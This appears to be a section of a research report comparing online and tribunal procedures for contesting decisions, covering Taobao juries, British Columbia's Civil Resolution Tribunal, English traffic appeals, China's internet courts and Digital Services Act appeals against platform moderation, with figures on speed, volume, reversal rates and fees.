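In 2012 the Chinese company Alibaba began letting users of its Taobao marketplace decide disputes. If a seller refused a refund, the buyer could take the case either to Taobao's customer service or to a panel of volunteer jurors. Jurors needed an account at least a year old and a good credit history, and had to complete some training and pass a test. They saw the evidence without the parties' names and voted separately, and the first side to reach the required number of votes won. Jurors earned points but no money. By the end of 2018 they had decided 16 million cases.

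Kwan, Yang and Zhang, in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, examined 618,329 refund disputes on Taobao from June 2016 to February 2018. For part of this period a side needed seven votes to win, and the median case took 73 minutes. When Taobao required 16 votes, the median was 22 hours. Taobao says its customer service normally took three to four days. Buyers chose between crowd-judging and customer service, so the two groups of cases may have differed, but the gap is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

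The most active 1% of Taobao's jurors, about 1,550 people, cast more than 70% of the 6.2 million votes. More than half of all votes came from people who had already voted on thousands of cases. Taobao had in effect recruited a small, experienced and unpaid workforce. Few organisations could do the same for decisions about benefits or insurance, where the evidence is private and the work is less entertaining.

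Sellers complained that juries favoured buyers, because about 80% of jurors were buyers. Kwan and colleagues compared how the two groups voted on the same case and found that jurors who were sellers were about 10% more likely to vote for the seller. The gap was as wide as 23 percentage points among beginners, but it shrank by 95% by the time a juror had typical experience. The researchers estimate that this bias changed the result in no more than 2% of cases. In their simulations, raising the threshold from seven votes to 16 reduced that share only slightly, while sending close cases to experienced jurors reduced it by 40% or more. The researchers could not measure how often juries were right, because they had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with.

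Some juries also heard complaints against Taobao itself. In *You Be the Judge*, an excerpt from a book on Chinese e-commerce, Liu reports that sellers could challenge penalties they thought Taobao had imposed unfairly, and that feedback from jurors led to changes in more than 140 policies in 2013 alone. These sellers had a better hearing than Jasmine Ault because the jurors did not work for the company that had imposed the penalty. But Taobao chose which kinds of cases went to a jury, and a party who disliked the verdict could ask Taobao's employees to re-examine the case. Kwan and colleagues studied only refund disputes, so their data do not show how often juries ruled against Taobao.

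Alibaba now uses juries frequently on Xianyu, its marketplace for second-hand goods. For *CyberJurors*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 cases from a Chinese e-commerce platform to test AI jurors. They report that finding the 17 human volunteers for each case typically took several days. Sellers won 62.6% of these cases, whereas on Taobao sellers had received about 41% of the votes in an average case. Differences in the products and evidence may explain this gap, but it is a reason not to assume that all juries of shoppers favour buyers.

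### British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

The Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016. It hears small claims of up to C$5,000, condominium (strata) disputes, some claims about vehicle accidents and a few other matters. People start with the Solution Explorer, a free online questionnaire that provides legal information and template letters. They can then file a claim and negotiate with the other side on the tribunal's platform. If this fails, a case manager tries to help them settle, and a tribunal member decides any remaining case, usually on written evidence. Over 99% of participants use the online service, though the tribunal also accepts claims by post, by phone and in person.

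The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes a service that closes more cases every year and still takes longer over each one:

| Year to March | New applications | Closed | Open at year end | Mean days to resolve | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,260 | 4,755 | 4,447 | 150 | 123 |
| 2024 | 7,815 | 6,126 | 6,166 | 208 | 189 |
| 2025 | 8,806 | 6,928 | 8,044 | 277 | 217 |

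At the rate it closed cases in 2024/25, the Civil Resolution Tribunal would need about 14 months to clear its open cases, even if nobody filed another claim. It blames the backlog on rising demand and on a budget that left it short of staff and members. The backlog has kept growing since, though more slowly. In one month of mid-2026, the tribunal received 906 new disputes and closed 848, leaving about 9,870 open.

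A strike showed how much the tribunal depends on its employees. Its unionised staff stopped work on 22 September 2025 and returned on 27 October. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Key Statistics October 2025* (2025) reports that the tribunal closed about 55% fewer disputes than usual in October. A postal strike was also affecting the tribunal, so the staff strike may not account for the whole drop.

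Times also vary widely by type of dispute. In 2024/25, small claims took 250 days on average, strata disputes 352 and motor vehicle injury claims 378. Claims about intimate images shared without consent took 58 days. The tribunal handles these first, skips the negotiation stage and assigns a case manager from the beginning. There were only 148 of these claims, so they show what the tribunal can do for a small group it prioritizes.

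Two types of vehicle claim most resemble a contest against an automated decision, because a person is challenging the assessment of a large organisation, the province's public insurer, ICBC. Disputes over accident benefits took 349 days on average, although the tribunal gives them priority, and 35% needed a final decision. Disputes over who was responsible for an accident took 293 days on average, and 15% needed a final decision. Agreement or withdrawal ended 72% of the disputes over responsibility, so a large organisation does sometimes settle with an individual opponent, or at least wear them down.

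The records do not distinguish well between people who resolved their dispute and people who gave up. The tribunal reports that people resolved or withdrew 54% of all disputes in 2024/25, and notes that many withdraw because they have reached an agreement. But in one month of figures from mid-2026, people withdrew 232 small claims and formally settled only 22. Some of the 232 had no doubt been paid, but others may have grown tired of waiting. The same problem arises with the Solution Explorer, which people used 35,146 times in 2024/25. Only a quarter of those uses led to a claim, which the tribunal takes as a sign that many people solved the problem themselves. Because the tool is anonymous, the tribunal cannot tell how many gave up.

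Default decisions finish cases faster. A party loses by default if it does not respond or does not supply what the reviewer needs, and the tribunal will generally assume that a respondent who stays silent is liable. Defaults and similar penalties for breaking the tribunal's rules ended 39% of small claims in 2018/19 and 22% in 2024/25. The tribunal has been trying to get more people to respond, which makes the process fairer but gives its staff more contested cases. The fall may not have lasted, since the share was 35% in the month from mid-2026, though one month is too short a period to be sure. Defaults can also be wrong, and the tribunal canceled them in 73 of the 83 requests it considered in 2024/25, generally because the respondent had never received the notice.

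In the tribunal's survey that year, 80% of participants said that it had treated them fairly throughout, but only 487 people replied to about 11,000 invitations (4%). Applicants made up 71% of those who replied and respondents only 20%. The tribunal also surveyed people while it was preparing their cases for a final decision, before they knew whether they had won. The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how all users feel, especially those who lost. The share who thought the tribunal had handled their dispute in a timely way fell from 67% to 51% in two years, a trend that is more believable because it agrees with the tribunal's own records. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026), from August, one of the 28 people who replied asked the responsible minister to hire more staff.

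The tribunal spent an average of C$2,109 per closed dispute in 2024/25. Users' fees covered about 4% of its expenses and the province paid the rest. Costs varied widely, and the tribunal cannot break them down, but it says small claims generally cost less. It closed between 62 and 75 disputes per employee, depending on whether one counts staff at the start or the end of the year. At those rates, a million contests a year would need at least 13,000 employees and cost over C$2 billion. These figures are closer to an upper estimate, because many contests over automated decisions would be simpler than a dispute about a leaking condominium roof. Still, the expense explains why nobody proposes giving every suspended account holder a case manager.

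Written procedures also have limits that more staff would not remove. In 2024 British Columbia's Supreme Court overturned a tribunal's decision about alterations to a strata property. The owner said the president of the building's council had approved the alterations. The court found that the tribunal had not adequately considered whether it needed an oral hearing to determine if this was true.

### Traffic penalties in England and Wales

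The Traffic Penalty Tribunal hears appeals against penalties for parking, driving in bus lanes, ignoring traffic restrictions and failing to pay road charges. It covers Wales and England outside London. Officers on the street usually issue parking penalties, but cameras provide the evidence for most of the others. A motorist must first ask the council or other authority to cancel the penalty. If the authority refuses, the motorist can appeal online, free of charge, to an independent lawyer. More than 300 enforcing authorities jointly fund the tribunal, as the law requires.

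The Traffic Penalty Tribunal closed 72% of cases within 28 days, according to its *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026). The report's opening summary also says that 25% closed within a week and over 40% within two, but its chart shows about 19% and 34%. By either set of figures, the tribunal is many times faster than its counterpart in British Columbia, and it says it has no backlog. By contrast, *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly January to March 2026* (2026) reports 860,000 open cases across the tribunals run by the country's central courts service, up 16% in a year.

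Much of the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's speed comes from the kind of cases it hears, though it also has good software and about 94% of its appellants file online. The authority already has the photographs and the paperwork. The adjudicator has to decide whether a contravention took place and whether one of a short list of legal grounds applies, and cannot reduce the penalty or take account of mitigating circumstances. The tribunal's 22 adjudicators, nearly all part-time, made about 16,500 decisions in the year, an average of 750 each, and gave written reasons for every one. They held a hearing by phone or video in a fifth of these cases and decided the rest on the documents.

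Adjudicators can only be this quick because the law gives them so little to consider, and some appellants find the result harsh. A company whose vehicle broke down in a Welsh parking bay could not move it until the next afternoon because it had to charge a battery pack first. The adjudicator held that this was mitigation, not a ground of appeal, and the company had to pay £50. A private-hire driver in Nottingham used a bus lane at night, when private-hire vehicles are allowed to. A camera correctly recorded his car but could not establish whether the car had a valid licence, and he lost because he did not produce the licence for the relevant date. Many automated decisions will raise the same problem, because accurate data may not include the fact that matters.

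Motorists won 7,152 of the 21,514 appeals that the tribunal determined in 2025–26, or 33%. The authority did not contest 4,831 of the successful appeals, often because the motorist had sent new evidence, such as proof of having sold the car. Where the authority contested the appeal and the motorist did not withdraw, adjudicators allowed about 19% of appeals. In clean air zones, where cameras identify vehicles whose owners have not paid the charge, motorists won 45% of appeals, and authorities did not contest four-fifths of the successful ones.

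So most successful motorists won because the authority, which had already rejected their complaint once, looked at the case again, without an adjudicator having to rule on the penalty. New evidence explains some of these reversals, but an authority also has more reason to check its work when an outsider is about to read the file. An external reviewer of automated decisions could have a similar effect on internal appeals without deciding every case.

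### China's internet courts

China opened an internet court in Hangzhou in 2017 and later added courts in Beijing and Guangzhou. These are ordinary courts with human judges who work mostly online, and in their first years they mainly took disputes that arose online, such as those over shopping, copyright and online loans. By October 2019 they had accepted close to 120,000 cases. Hearings averaged 45 minutes and cases 38 days, about half the usual time, according to a Supreme People's Court white paper cited in Xinhua's *China's online courts reduce case handling time by half* (2019). Xinhua's *China's internet courts cut trial time by 70 percent* (2020) reported that, a year later, the president of the Supreme People's Court gave averages of 29 minutes and 42 days, and a saving of 57% over traditional litigation.

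These official figures come from the institution that runs the courts, and they compare different kinds of cases. A dispute over an online purchase comes with digital records of the order, payment and messages, so it would probably move faster than the average lawsuit in any court. The white paper also reports that up to 98% of parties accepted the first judgment without appealing. They may have thought the judgments fair or decided that a small sum was not worth an appeal.

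The courts had automated their paperwork, but judges still decided the cases. In its first year the Beijing court had 35 judges and 105 assistants and clerks. Software wrote all of its standard documents, such as summonses, and about half the text of its judgments, rulings and settlements, according to China Justice Observer, a legal news site. China Daily's *Beijing internet court handles mountains of casework online* reported that the court averaged 40 days per case.

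The fast averages come from a caseload that the internet courts are now giving up. Marks & Clerk's *China adjusts Internet Court jurisdiction for digital disputes* explains that on 1 November 2025 the Supreme People's Court sent more of their routine online cases back to local courts so that the internet courts could concentrate on new and complex ones. These include disputes over personal data and, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, over AI algorithms. The change makes the three courts more relevant to automated decisions but will probably make them slower.

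### What speed depends on

The different systems measure time in different ways, so the figures support only a rough comparison:

| System | Who decides | Volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay, unpaid items | Software, with staff for second appeals | Millions of cases a year | Buyer has 7 days to reply |
| Taobao juries, seven-vote rule | Volunteers | 16 million cases by 2018, under all voting rules | Median 73 minutes |
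| Traffic Penalty Tribunal | Part-time lawyers | 21,514 appeals determined in 2025–26 | 72% within 28 days |
| China's internet courts | Judges | About 120,000 cases accepted by October 2019 | Mean 42 days (2020) |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | Staff and tribunal members | 8,806 applications in 2024/25 | Mean 277 days |

Automation saves the most time when it removes the need for a human decision, as eBay's automatic appeals did. Automating the steps around the decision helps less. The Civil Resolution Tribunal has an online questionnaire, a negotiation platform and digital files, yet its average time nearly doubled in two years because cases arrived faster than people could deal with them. (Courts in the United States have also moved some procedures online, and studies of those can separate the effect of the software from that of the caseload.)

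When people decide cases, the speed depends on how many of them are available. The British Columbia strike is the clearest evidence, but Taobao's jury cases also took far longer when a result required 16 votes than when it required seven. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's budget did not keep up with a 66% rise in applications over three years. A company facing a sudden increase in complaints, perhaps because people have started to draft them with AI, could fall behind within weeks.

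The type of dispute matters at least as much. A reviewer can quickly answer a narrow question from records the organisation already holds, such as whether a car was in a bus lane or whether a payment arrived. Many contests over automated decisions are like this, for example when a lender has used the wrong income. Others require judgement, such as whether a post was satire or whether a claimant is too ill to work, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal's strata and injury cases are a better guide to how long those might take. Legislators can make these disputes quicker to resolve by narrowing the grounds of appeal, as the traffic rules do, but then some people with a reasonable complaint will lose.

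Getting the remedy takes extra time unless whoever decides the dispute controls the money. Taobao can freeze a disputed payment or take a refund from the deposit the seller keeps with it. A winner at the Civil Resolution Tribunal gets an order that works like a court order but may have to go to court to enforce it, and participants often complain about this in the tribunal's surveys. The 277 days do not include enforcement. Control of the money also has to last until the buyer can tell whether the goods are genuine. Alibaba's payment service held buyers' money for up to 15 days, but a buyer of rose seeds cannot tell for months whether they are genuine. Liu reports that fake seeds flooded Taobao's rose seed market until it collapsed.

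When someone contests an automated decision, the organisation that made it usually controls what the person wants back, such as an account, a benefit or an insurance payment. eBay had similar control over refunds but, unlike Meta in Ault's case, was not a party to the dispute. An outside reviewer would need the power to compel the organisation to act. A deposit like the one Taobao takes from sellers would let the reviewer pay a successful claimant directly, but it could not restore a closed account.

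## Appeals against content moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's appeal system for social media and other online platforms is the closest existing equivalent to online dispute resolution for automated decisions. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, users can contest a platform's decision about a post or account with the platform and with an independent body, online and free of charge. Unlike most eBay disputes, these disputes are between a user and the company that made the decision, and software makes a large share of the decisions.

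Platforms must give users a "statement of reasons" for each restriction and send a copy to a public database. In the 180 days to early September 2026, 367 platforms filed 3.8 billion statements, about 21 million a day, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. The platforms classed 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The share would be higher if it included decisions in which an employee mostly followed the software.

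The 43% covers much more than social media. Two of the three most reported violations are unsafe or prohibited products and missing consumer information, so many of the statements are presumably about marketplace listings. Platforms fill in the forms themselves, and *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) cites an early study of ten days of data that found inconsistencies for this reason. The DSA (Council of the EU, 2022) also requires platforms to report indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, but the platforms supply those numbers too.

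### Appeals to the platform

Article 20, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, gives users at least six months to complain to the platform. They can contest the removal or demotion of a post, the suspension of an account or the loss of income from their content. People who reported somebody else's post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds. Either way, it must give reasons and tell the user about outside review. It must act "without undue delay", but the article sets no fixed deadline.

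Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This is less than it seems. A commentary published by Verfassungsblog (2024), a site for legal scholars, points out that "supervision" seems to leave room for staff to oversee the process at a high level without examining every complaint. A user whose appeal fails within minutes, as Jasmine Ault's did, would then find it hard to show that the platform had broken the rule. (The GDPR, where it applies, lets people obtain human intervention in their own case.)

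The volume of appeals is large, but not obviously too large for human staff to review. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in about two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. If each appeal took a person three minutes, which is a guess, reviewing them all would have required about 2,600 full-time staff across all the platforms for those two years.

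Users appealed only about 1% of platforms' decisions, by a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that platforms restricted content at the rate in the 2026 database for two years, which would total about 15 billion decisions, but volumes have varied.

Users choose which decisions to appeal, so the 30% reversal rate is not an error rate for all moderation decisions. Some decisions may also have been reversed without anyone finding a mistake. eBay granted every first appeal against a strike without reviewing it, and a platform could do something similar with minor penalties. The Commission's totals do not separate appeals that a person considered from those that software handled.

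*Rights without reach* (2025) describes the system from the user's side. It was published by HateAid, a German group that supports people facing online abuse. HateAid reported illegal content to very large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025, then pursued internal complaints and out-of-court dispute settlement. It found serious deficiencies in how platforms had implemented the new rules. HateAid campaigns on this subject and chose the content it reported, so its test is better evidence that the problems exist than of how common they are.

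### Appeals to an outside body

A user who disagrees with a platform's decision can take it to any certified dispute settlement body that covers the platform and works in a suitable language. Article 21 does not require an internal appeal first, and the user can still go to court at any stage. National regulators certify the bodies for up to five years. Each body must be independent of platforms and users, have relevant expertise, and pay its members in a way that does not depend on who wins. It has 90 days to reach a decision, or 180 in complex cases, as the Czech telecoms regulator (CTU) explains in *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*.

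The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* listed nine bodies in April 2026. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, announced another in June in *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026), and there were eleven by September. Some cover everything, but others specialise. Platform Control, in Germany, started with YouTube, Google Maps, Reddit and three dating apps, while ADROIT, in Malta, covers shopping, booking, gambling and crowdfunding sites.

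The cost rules favour the user. If the dispute settlement body finds for the user, the platform pays all the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If it finds for the platform, the user owes the platform nothing, unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. Under Article 21, as reproduced by Prighter, a body can charge users no more than a nominal fee and platforms no more than its costs.

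The rules on outcomes favour the platform. The platform must engage with the dispute settlement body in good faith, but the body cannot impose a settlement, so a user can win and still get nothing.

### Winning by default

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, publishes some of the most detailed figures. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. After a user fills in a short form, staff check that the dispute is within scope and ask the platform for the content. They then decide whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. They do not rule on whether content is illegal, and they cannot take cases about hacked accounts or copyright.

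Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes in the year, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The centre made 10,285 decisions, taking 65 days on average, and users won 88% of them.

In 7,378 of those decisions, however, nobody at the centre had reviewed the disputed content. If a platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default, and these defaults account for 81% of users' wins. Staff reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases, overturning the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%) and upholding it in 1,193.

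That 59% combines quite different disputes:

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Reviewed | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of their account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| Removal of their content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Failure to remove someone else's content | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |

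(The number of defaults on accounts is what remains after subtracting the other two rows from the total, so it includes a few disputes about pages and groups.)

Almost three-quarters of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted a platform to take something down. Campaign groups brought many of these cases, and three groups together brought more than 1,000. When people contested a decision against their own post or account, reviewers overturned it just under half the time.

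The few suspensions that staff could review suggest that the defaults were not simply cases the platforms knew they would lose. If users had won unreviewed disputes at the same rate as reviewed disputes of the same type, they would have won about 47% of all decisions instead of 88%. The 47% figure is only an illustration, because platforms may have sent the material they could find most easily or the cases they were most confident about. If they sent the cases they were most confident about, the true figure would be higher.

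Appeals Centre Europe can review many disputes about content left up partly because the content is still online, so staff can open the user's link even if the platform sends nothing. When a post is deleted or an account is closed, only the platform has the post or the account's file. Most other automated decisions present the same problem, since a bank or benefits agency holds the records a reviewer would need. A body reviewing those decisions would need the power to obtain records, or to issue a binding default decision when the institution doesn't provide them. If a platform ignores the centre, the centre can only issue a recommendation, whereas British Columbia's tribunal can issue an enforceable order.

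The platforms have given several explanations for the missing material. Some told the centre that they could not find the content, although the user had supplied all the details the platform had agreed were enough. Others sent only the short biography from the user's profile, or argued that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21, which the centre disputes. YouTube initially sent nothing and said that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* (2025). The two have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has begun to send content.

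Platforms' failure to send evidence to dispute bodies may be partly a technical problem. Eder, Russo and colleagues note in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms struggle to track a moderation decision from start to finish, which makes it hard to assemble an account's history. But Meta sent material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. If it could not find the evidence for the other 98%, it has a problem with how it suspends accounts as well as with how it handles appeals.

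Even when the material arrives, the centre's review of a suspension is narrow because it asks only for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. If the platform closed the account after several violations, checking the last one does not show whether the earlier ones were real.

### What happens after a win

Appeals Centre Europe does not know how often platforms carry out its decisions, because they do not consistently report back. TikTok reinstated a Romanian user's content after the centre found that it was not hate speech. Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude in March 2026, about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute. But by mid-April, TikTok had not removed a news video with a faked voiceover about the war in Ukraine, although the centre had found that it broke TikTok's policy. The three campaign groups received more than 1,000 decisions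 on their disputes, and the centre knows of only a handful that platforms implemented.

User Rights, a body in Berlin, has better data because it routinely asks platforms what they did. Its 2025 figures appear in the article by Eder and colleagues, who work for User Rights and for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software. User Rights calculates two measures of effectiveness. The first is how often the platform ends up treating the content as User Rights thinks it should:

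(early corrections + user wins carried out + platform decisions confirmed) ÷ cases

In an early correction, which User Rights calls an "immediate remedy", the platform reads the complaint and reverses its decision before User Rights has to rule. The overall rate of early correction was 64.9%, with TikTok near 90% and Meta's platforms around 13%.

The second measure is how often the user gets what they asked for, so it leaves out the cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform:

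(early corrections + user wins carried out) ÷ cases

This came to 69% for TikTok, 53% for LinkedIn and under 7% for Meta.

Neither measure is exactly an implementation rate, the share of decisions against a platform that the platform carries out. Together they give an approximate one if they use the same total. Of every 100 TikTok cases, users got what they wanted in 69, User Rights confirmed TikTok's decision in about 21, and TikTok did not follow the recommendation in the other 10. TikTok therefore gave users what they wanted in about 69 of the 79 cases where it should have, or 87%. The same calculation for Meta gives at most 7%.

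The difference between the two companies matters more than the average. Both operate under the same law, deal with the same body and handle enormous volumes, so scale alone cannot explain Meta's low figure. Non-binding decisions evidently can work if the company chooses to cooperate, but otherwise they give the user very little.

User Rights, like the centre in Dublin, often lacks evidence. In disputes about restricted content where it expected the platform to provide the material, it decided 66% without full information, nearly all of them for the user. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded proceedings, but the more useful figure is the 72.1% for proceedings with a substantive legal review.

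Early correction may be the most valuable part of the procedure. It ended 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, though the share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. The Central European Appeals Hub, a smaller body in Slovakia, recorded 16 early corrections in 165 concluded proceedings. As with traffic penalties in England and Wales, the prospect of outside review prompts the original decision-maker to reconsider, at little cost to anyone.

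If Jasmine Ault had lived in Dublin instead of Toronto, she could have appealed the closure of her Facebook account to an outside body. Based on these figures, she would probably have waited about two months and won by default without getting her account back.

### Reconciling the counts

The Commission's count of out-of-court disputes looks far too small compared with these records. It reported that the dispute settlement bodies had reviewed "over 1,800" disputes and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the closed ones, whereas Appeals Centre Europe alone received 24,000 disputes in a year and User Rights received 8,749.

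Most of the gap comes from what the Commission counted. Its figure covers only the first half of 2025 and only Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Appeals Centre Europe started taking Instagram cases in May 2025 and account suspensions in June. It received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. The Commission also counted the disputes that the bodies had reviewed, which were far fewer than they received. Appeals Centre Europe (2025) reported that it received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first ten months, to August 2025, but only about 3,300 were eligible and it had decided about 1,500. User Rights likewise declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible.

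The centre's two reports overlap by five months, so adding their totals would count some disputes twice. In June 2026, the centre's chief executive put the running total at over 30,000 disputes.

Even by the larger counts, outside disputes are rare compared with internal appeals. The two bodies together received about 33,000 disputes in a year, while platforms handled some 80 million internal appeals, or about 2,500 for every outside dispute. Many users do not know that the bodies exist, although the law requires platforms to tell them. TikTok told a network of the bodies that it expected to improve its notices by the end of 2025 but did not answer when the network followed up that December. Pinterest accounted for eight eligible disputes in about seven months.

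### The experiment behind the law

Researchers tested a version of Article 21 in a laboratory before it became law, which is unusual for legislation. They wanted to solve the problem of over-removal. Platforms may be fined or sued for leaving illegal material online, but removing lawful material usually does no more than annoy a user. In a 2004 Dutch test, a researcher posted a famous text from 1871, long out of copyright, and sent complaints in the name of an invented rights holder. Seven of ten internet providers took the text down.

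In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) modelled content moderation as a game for 148 students at Tilburg University. One player, the "provider", had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a path through it. Answering yes stood for removing a post, and answering no stood for keeping it. The other player, the "creator", had 30 seconds to study the same maze, because people usually know their own content better than a platform does. Both players started each round with 10 tokens.

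A removal cost the creator 4 tokens, whether or not it was correct. Each post that a provider wrongly kept added 10 percentage points to the risk of losing everything earned in that set of five rounds, but wrong removals did not add to this risk. The creator could pay 2 tokens to complain. The complaint had a 25% chance of reaching the provider, which then lost a token unless it changed its answer.

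In half of the experiment, a creator whose complaint had failed could also pay 5 tokens to go to an outside reviewer, which was a program that always ruled correctly. Creators who won got 8 tokens from the provider and recovered the 4 lost to the removal, while those who lost forfeited the fee. Apart from the small chance that the first complaint would work, pursuing a case to the end cost 7 tokens and returned 12 if the creator was right, so it was worth doing only for creators who were at least 58% sure of being right (7 ÷ 12). The fee was meant to discourage guesses.

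Without the reviewer, 42% of the providers' decisions were wrong, and 72% of those mistakes were removals. Creators learned that complaining was pointless and challenged only 12% of removals. When they could go to the reviewer, they challenged 44% of removals, and the share of cases that ended correctly rose from 58% to 75%.

Most of this improvement came from the reviewer correcting providers' mistakes. The providers' first decisions did not become significantly more accurate overall, but on the easy mazes the share of correct answers rose significantly, from 61% to 74%. Providers wrongly removed less content and wrongly kept somewhat more. They also earned less and creators earned more, while total earnings stayed about the same.

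The design partly guarantees this result, since a reviewer who never errs and whom everyone must obey can only improve the outcome. Husovec had also proposed the scheme himself in 2016. People's use of the remedy is more informative. They turned to the reviewer in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and they were right in 58 of those. This suggests that a low contest rate can be due more to a hopeless procedure than to satisfied users. Fiala and Husovec note that users often contest fewer than 1% of removals in real copyright disputes, similar to the rate of internal appeals under the DSA.

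The game models only part of the dispute bodies' current work. It was based on the assumption that platforms remove too much because they fear liability. But in the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, and most of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed were about content that a platform had refused to remove. The players were also people judging one maze at a time, whereas a platform adjusts software that makes millions of decisions. A few thousand fees may not be enough to make a platform change that software.

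### Who should pay

The Commission's first draft of the DSA, in 2020, closely followed the tested model. Decisions by outside bodies would bind the platform, and users would pay a fee that they got back if they won. Experts and policymakers feared that private bodies would take over the work of the courts, so lawmakers made the decisions non-binding. They also reduced the users' fee to an optional, nominal one.

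In practice, the fee for users has disappeared, while the platform pays whether it wins or loses. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) traces how this happened. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, and an Italian body dropped its €10 fee. A Hungarian body charged about €10 until new rules cut the fee to zero in March 2026. Users can pick any body that covers their dispute, so one that charges will tend to lose cases to one that does not.

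Sullivan and colleagues conclude that a fee structure meant to improve quality now encourages quantity, and they call for an empirical study before the flaw becomes fatal. They draw on experience with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which has run a working group of online platforms on dispute settlement for more than a year. Those platforms pay the fees and would benefit from fewer cases. CCIA, an industry association, had raised similar concerns in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), where it asked for guidance on reasonable fees and for safeguards against abuse.

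The bodies see the platforms as the main obstacle. Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, made their case in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* in June, three months before that criticism appeared. He argues that people use the bodies once they know about them, and that even non-binding decisions reveal patterns in platforms' mistakes and push platforms to reconsider. For example, the centre disagreed with platforms in 70% of the cases where they had left up posts reported as hate speech. He wants platforms to provide the missing material on suspensions. Eder and colleagues add that platforms could use the decisions to find badly calibrated software and so reduce the number of disputes they pay for. Appeals Centre Europe and User Rights both depend on having disputes to decide.

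There is little sign so far that free access has led to many hopeless cases. Users won 59% of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, compared with 64% in the laboratory, where they had to pay. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the centre first screens out almost half of its disputes as ineligible and the laboratory's reviewer was never wrong. But if many users were filing on a whim, they would probably lose more often.

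The critics' argument about the platforms' incentives is stronger. In the experiment, a provider paid only when it was wrong. A platform that pays the same fee whether its decision was right or wrong saves nothing by defending a correct decision or sending the evidence, and it can ignore the result. It saves money only if fewer people complain, which it can achieve by moderating better or by telling fewer users about the dispute settlement bodies.

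Bringing back a fee for users would not change this. Fiala and Husovec allowed for a charity or government to cover the user's share, and insisted only that platforms pay when they fail to defend a removal. Regulators could let platforms pay less when they win and more when they submit nothing. But a dispute body that earns more when a platform loses has a reason to rule against it, and users already choose the body. Assigning cases in rotation, as eBay did, would avoid part of that problem but require changing Article 21.

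Hungary's dispute settlement body charged users about €10 until March 2026 and nothing afterwards. Comparing cases from before and after the change would be a modest test of whether the fee deterred mainly weak complaints or complaints of all kinds. This is only one small body, and other things changed in the same period, including growing public awareness of the system, but the comparison would still be better evidence than either side has offered.

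## Field studies comparing online and ordinary procedures

Ideally, researchers would measure the effect of moving cases online by randomly assigning them to the online or the ordinary procedure. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where dozens of state and local courts have put traffic tickets, small claims and debt lawsuits online. The software in these courts mainly carries messages, and people make the decisions.

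### Two trials that could not randomise the platform

Harvard's Access to Justice Lab wanted to offer ODR to some people at random and compare their results with everyone else's. The researchers could not do this, so they randomised publicity for the platform instead (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, *Online Dispute Resolution of Low-Level Court Proceedings*, 2023). In one trial, some citations carried extra information about the platform. In the other, some people with traffic citations received a postcard encouraging them to use it. If the postcards had led many more people to use the platform, the researchers could have estimated its effect by comparing people who were sent one with people who were not.

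Neither trial got that far. One enrolled a single participant in several months before the researchers closed it. In the other, the postcards did not increase use of the platform, but they did get more people to resolve their citations, online or otherwise, and the effect was well above what similar reminders usually achieve. For comparison, *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020) reports that redesigned summonses and text reminders in New York City cut missed court appearances by 13 to 21%. Danser and Larson suggest in their slides, *Online Dispute Resolution*, that a reminder may work better when the task has become simpler. This is plausible, but the trial had no group without the platform, so the evidence comes from comparing its result with studies of other people in other courts.

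Publicity may still be useful despite the postcards' failure. According to ideas42's *Improving Traffic-Ticket Outcomes* (2024), redesigned court notices in Tulare County, California, raised timely responses to traffic citations by 7%. They also raised use of an online system for people who could not afford their fines by 140%, though that figure may reflect a low starting point. People can throw away a postcard more easily than the notice that tells them what they owe, so an organisation that wants people to contest its automated decisions should probably put the link in the decision itself.

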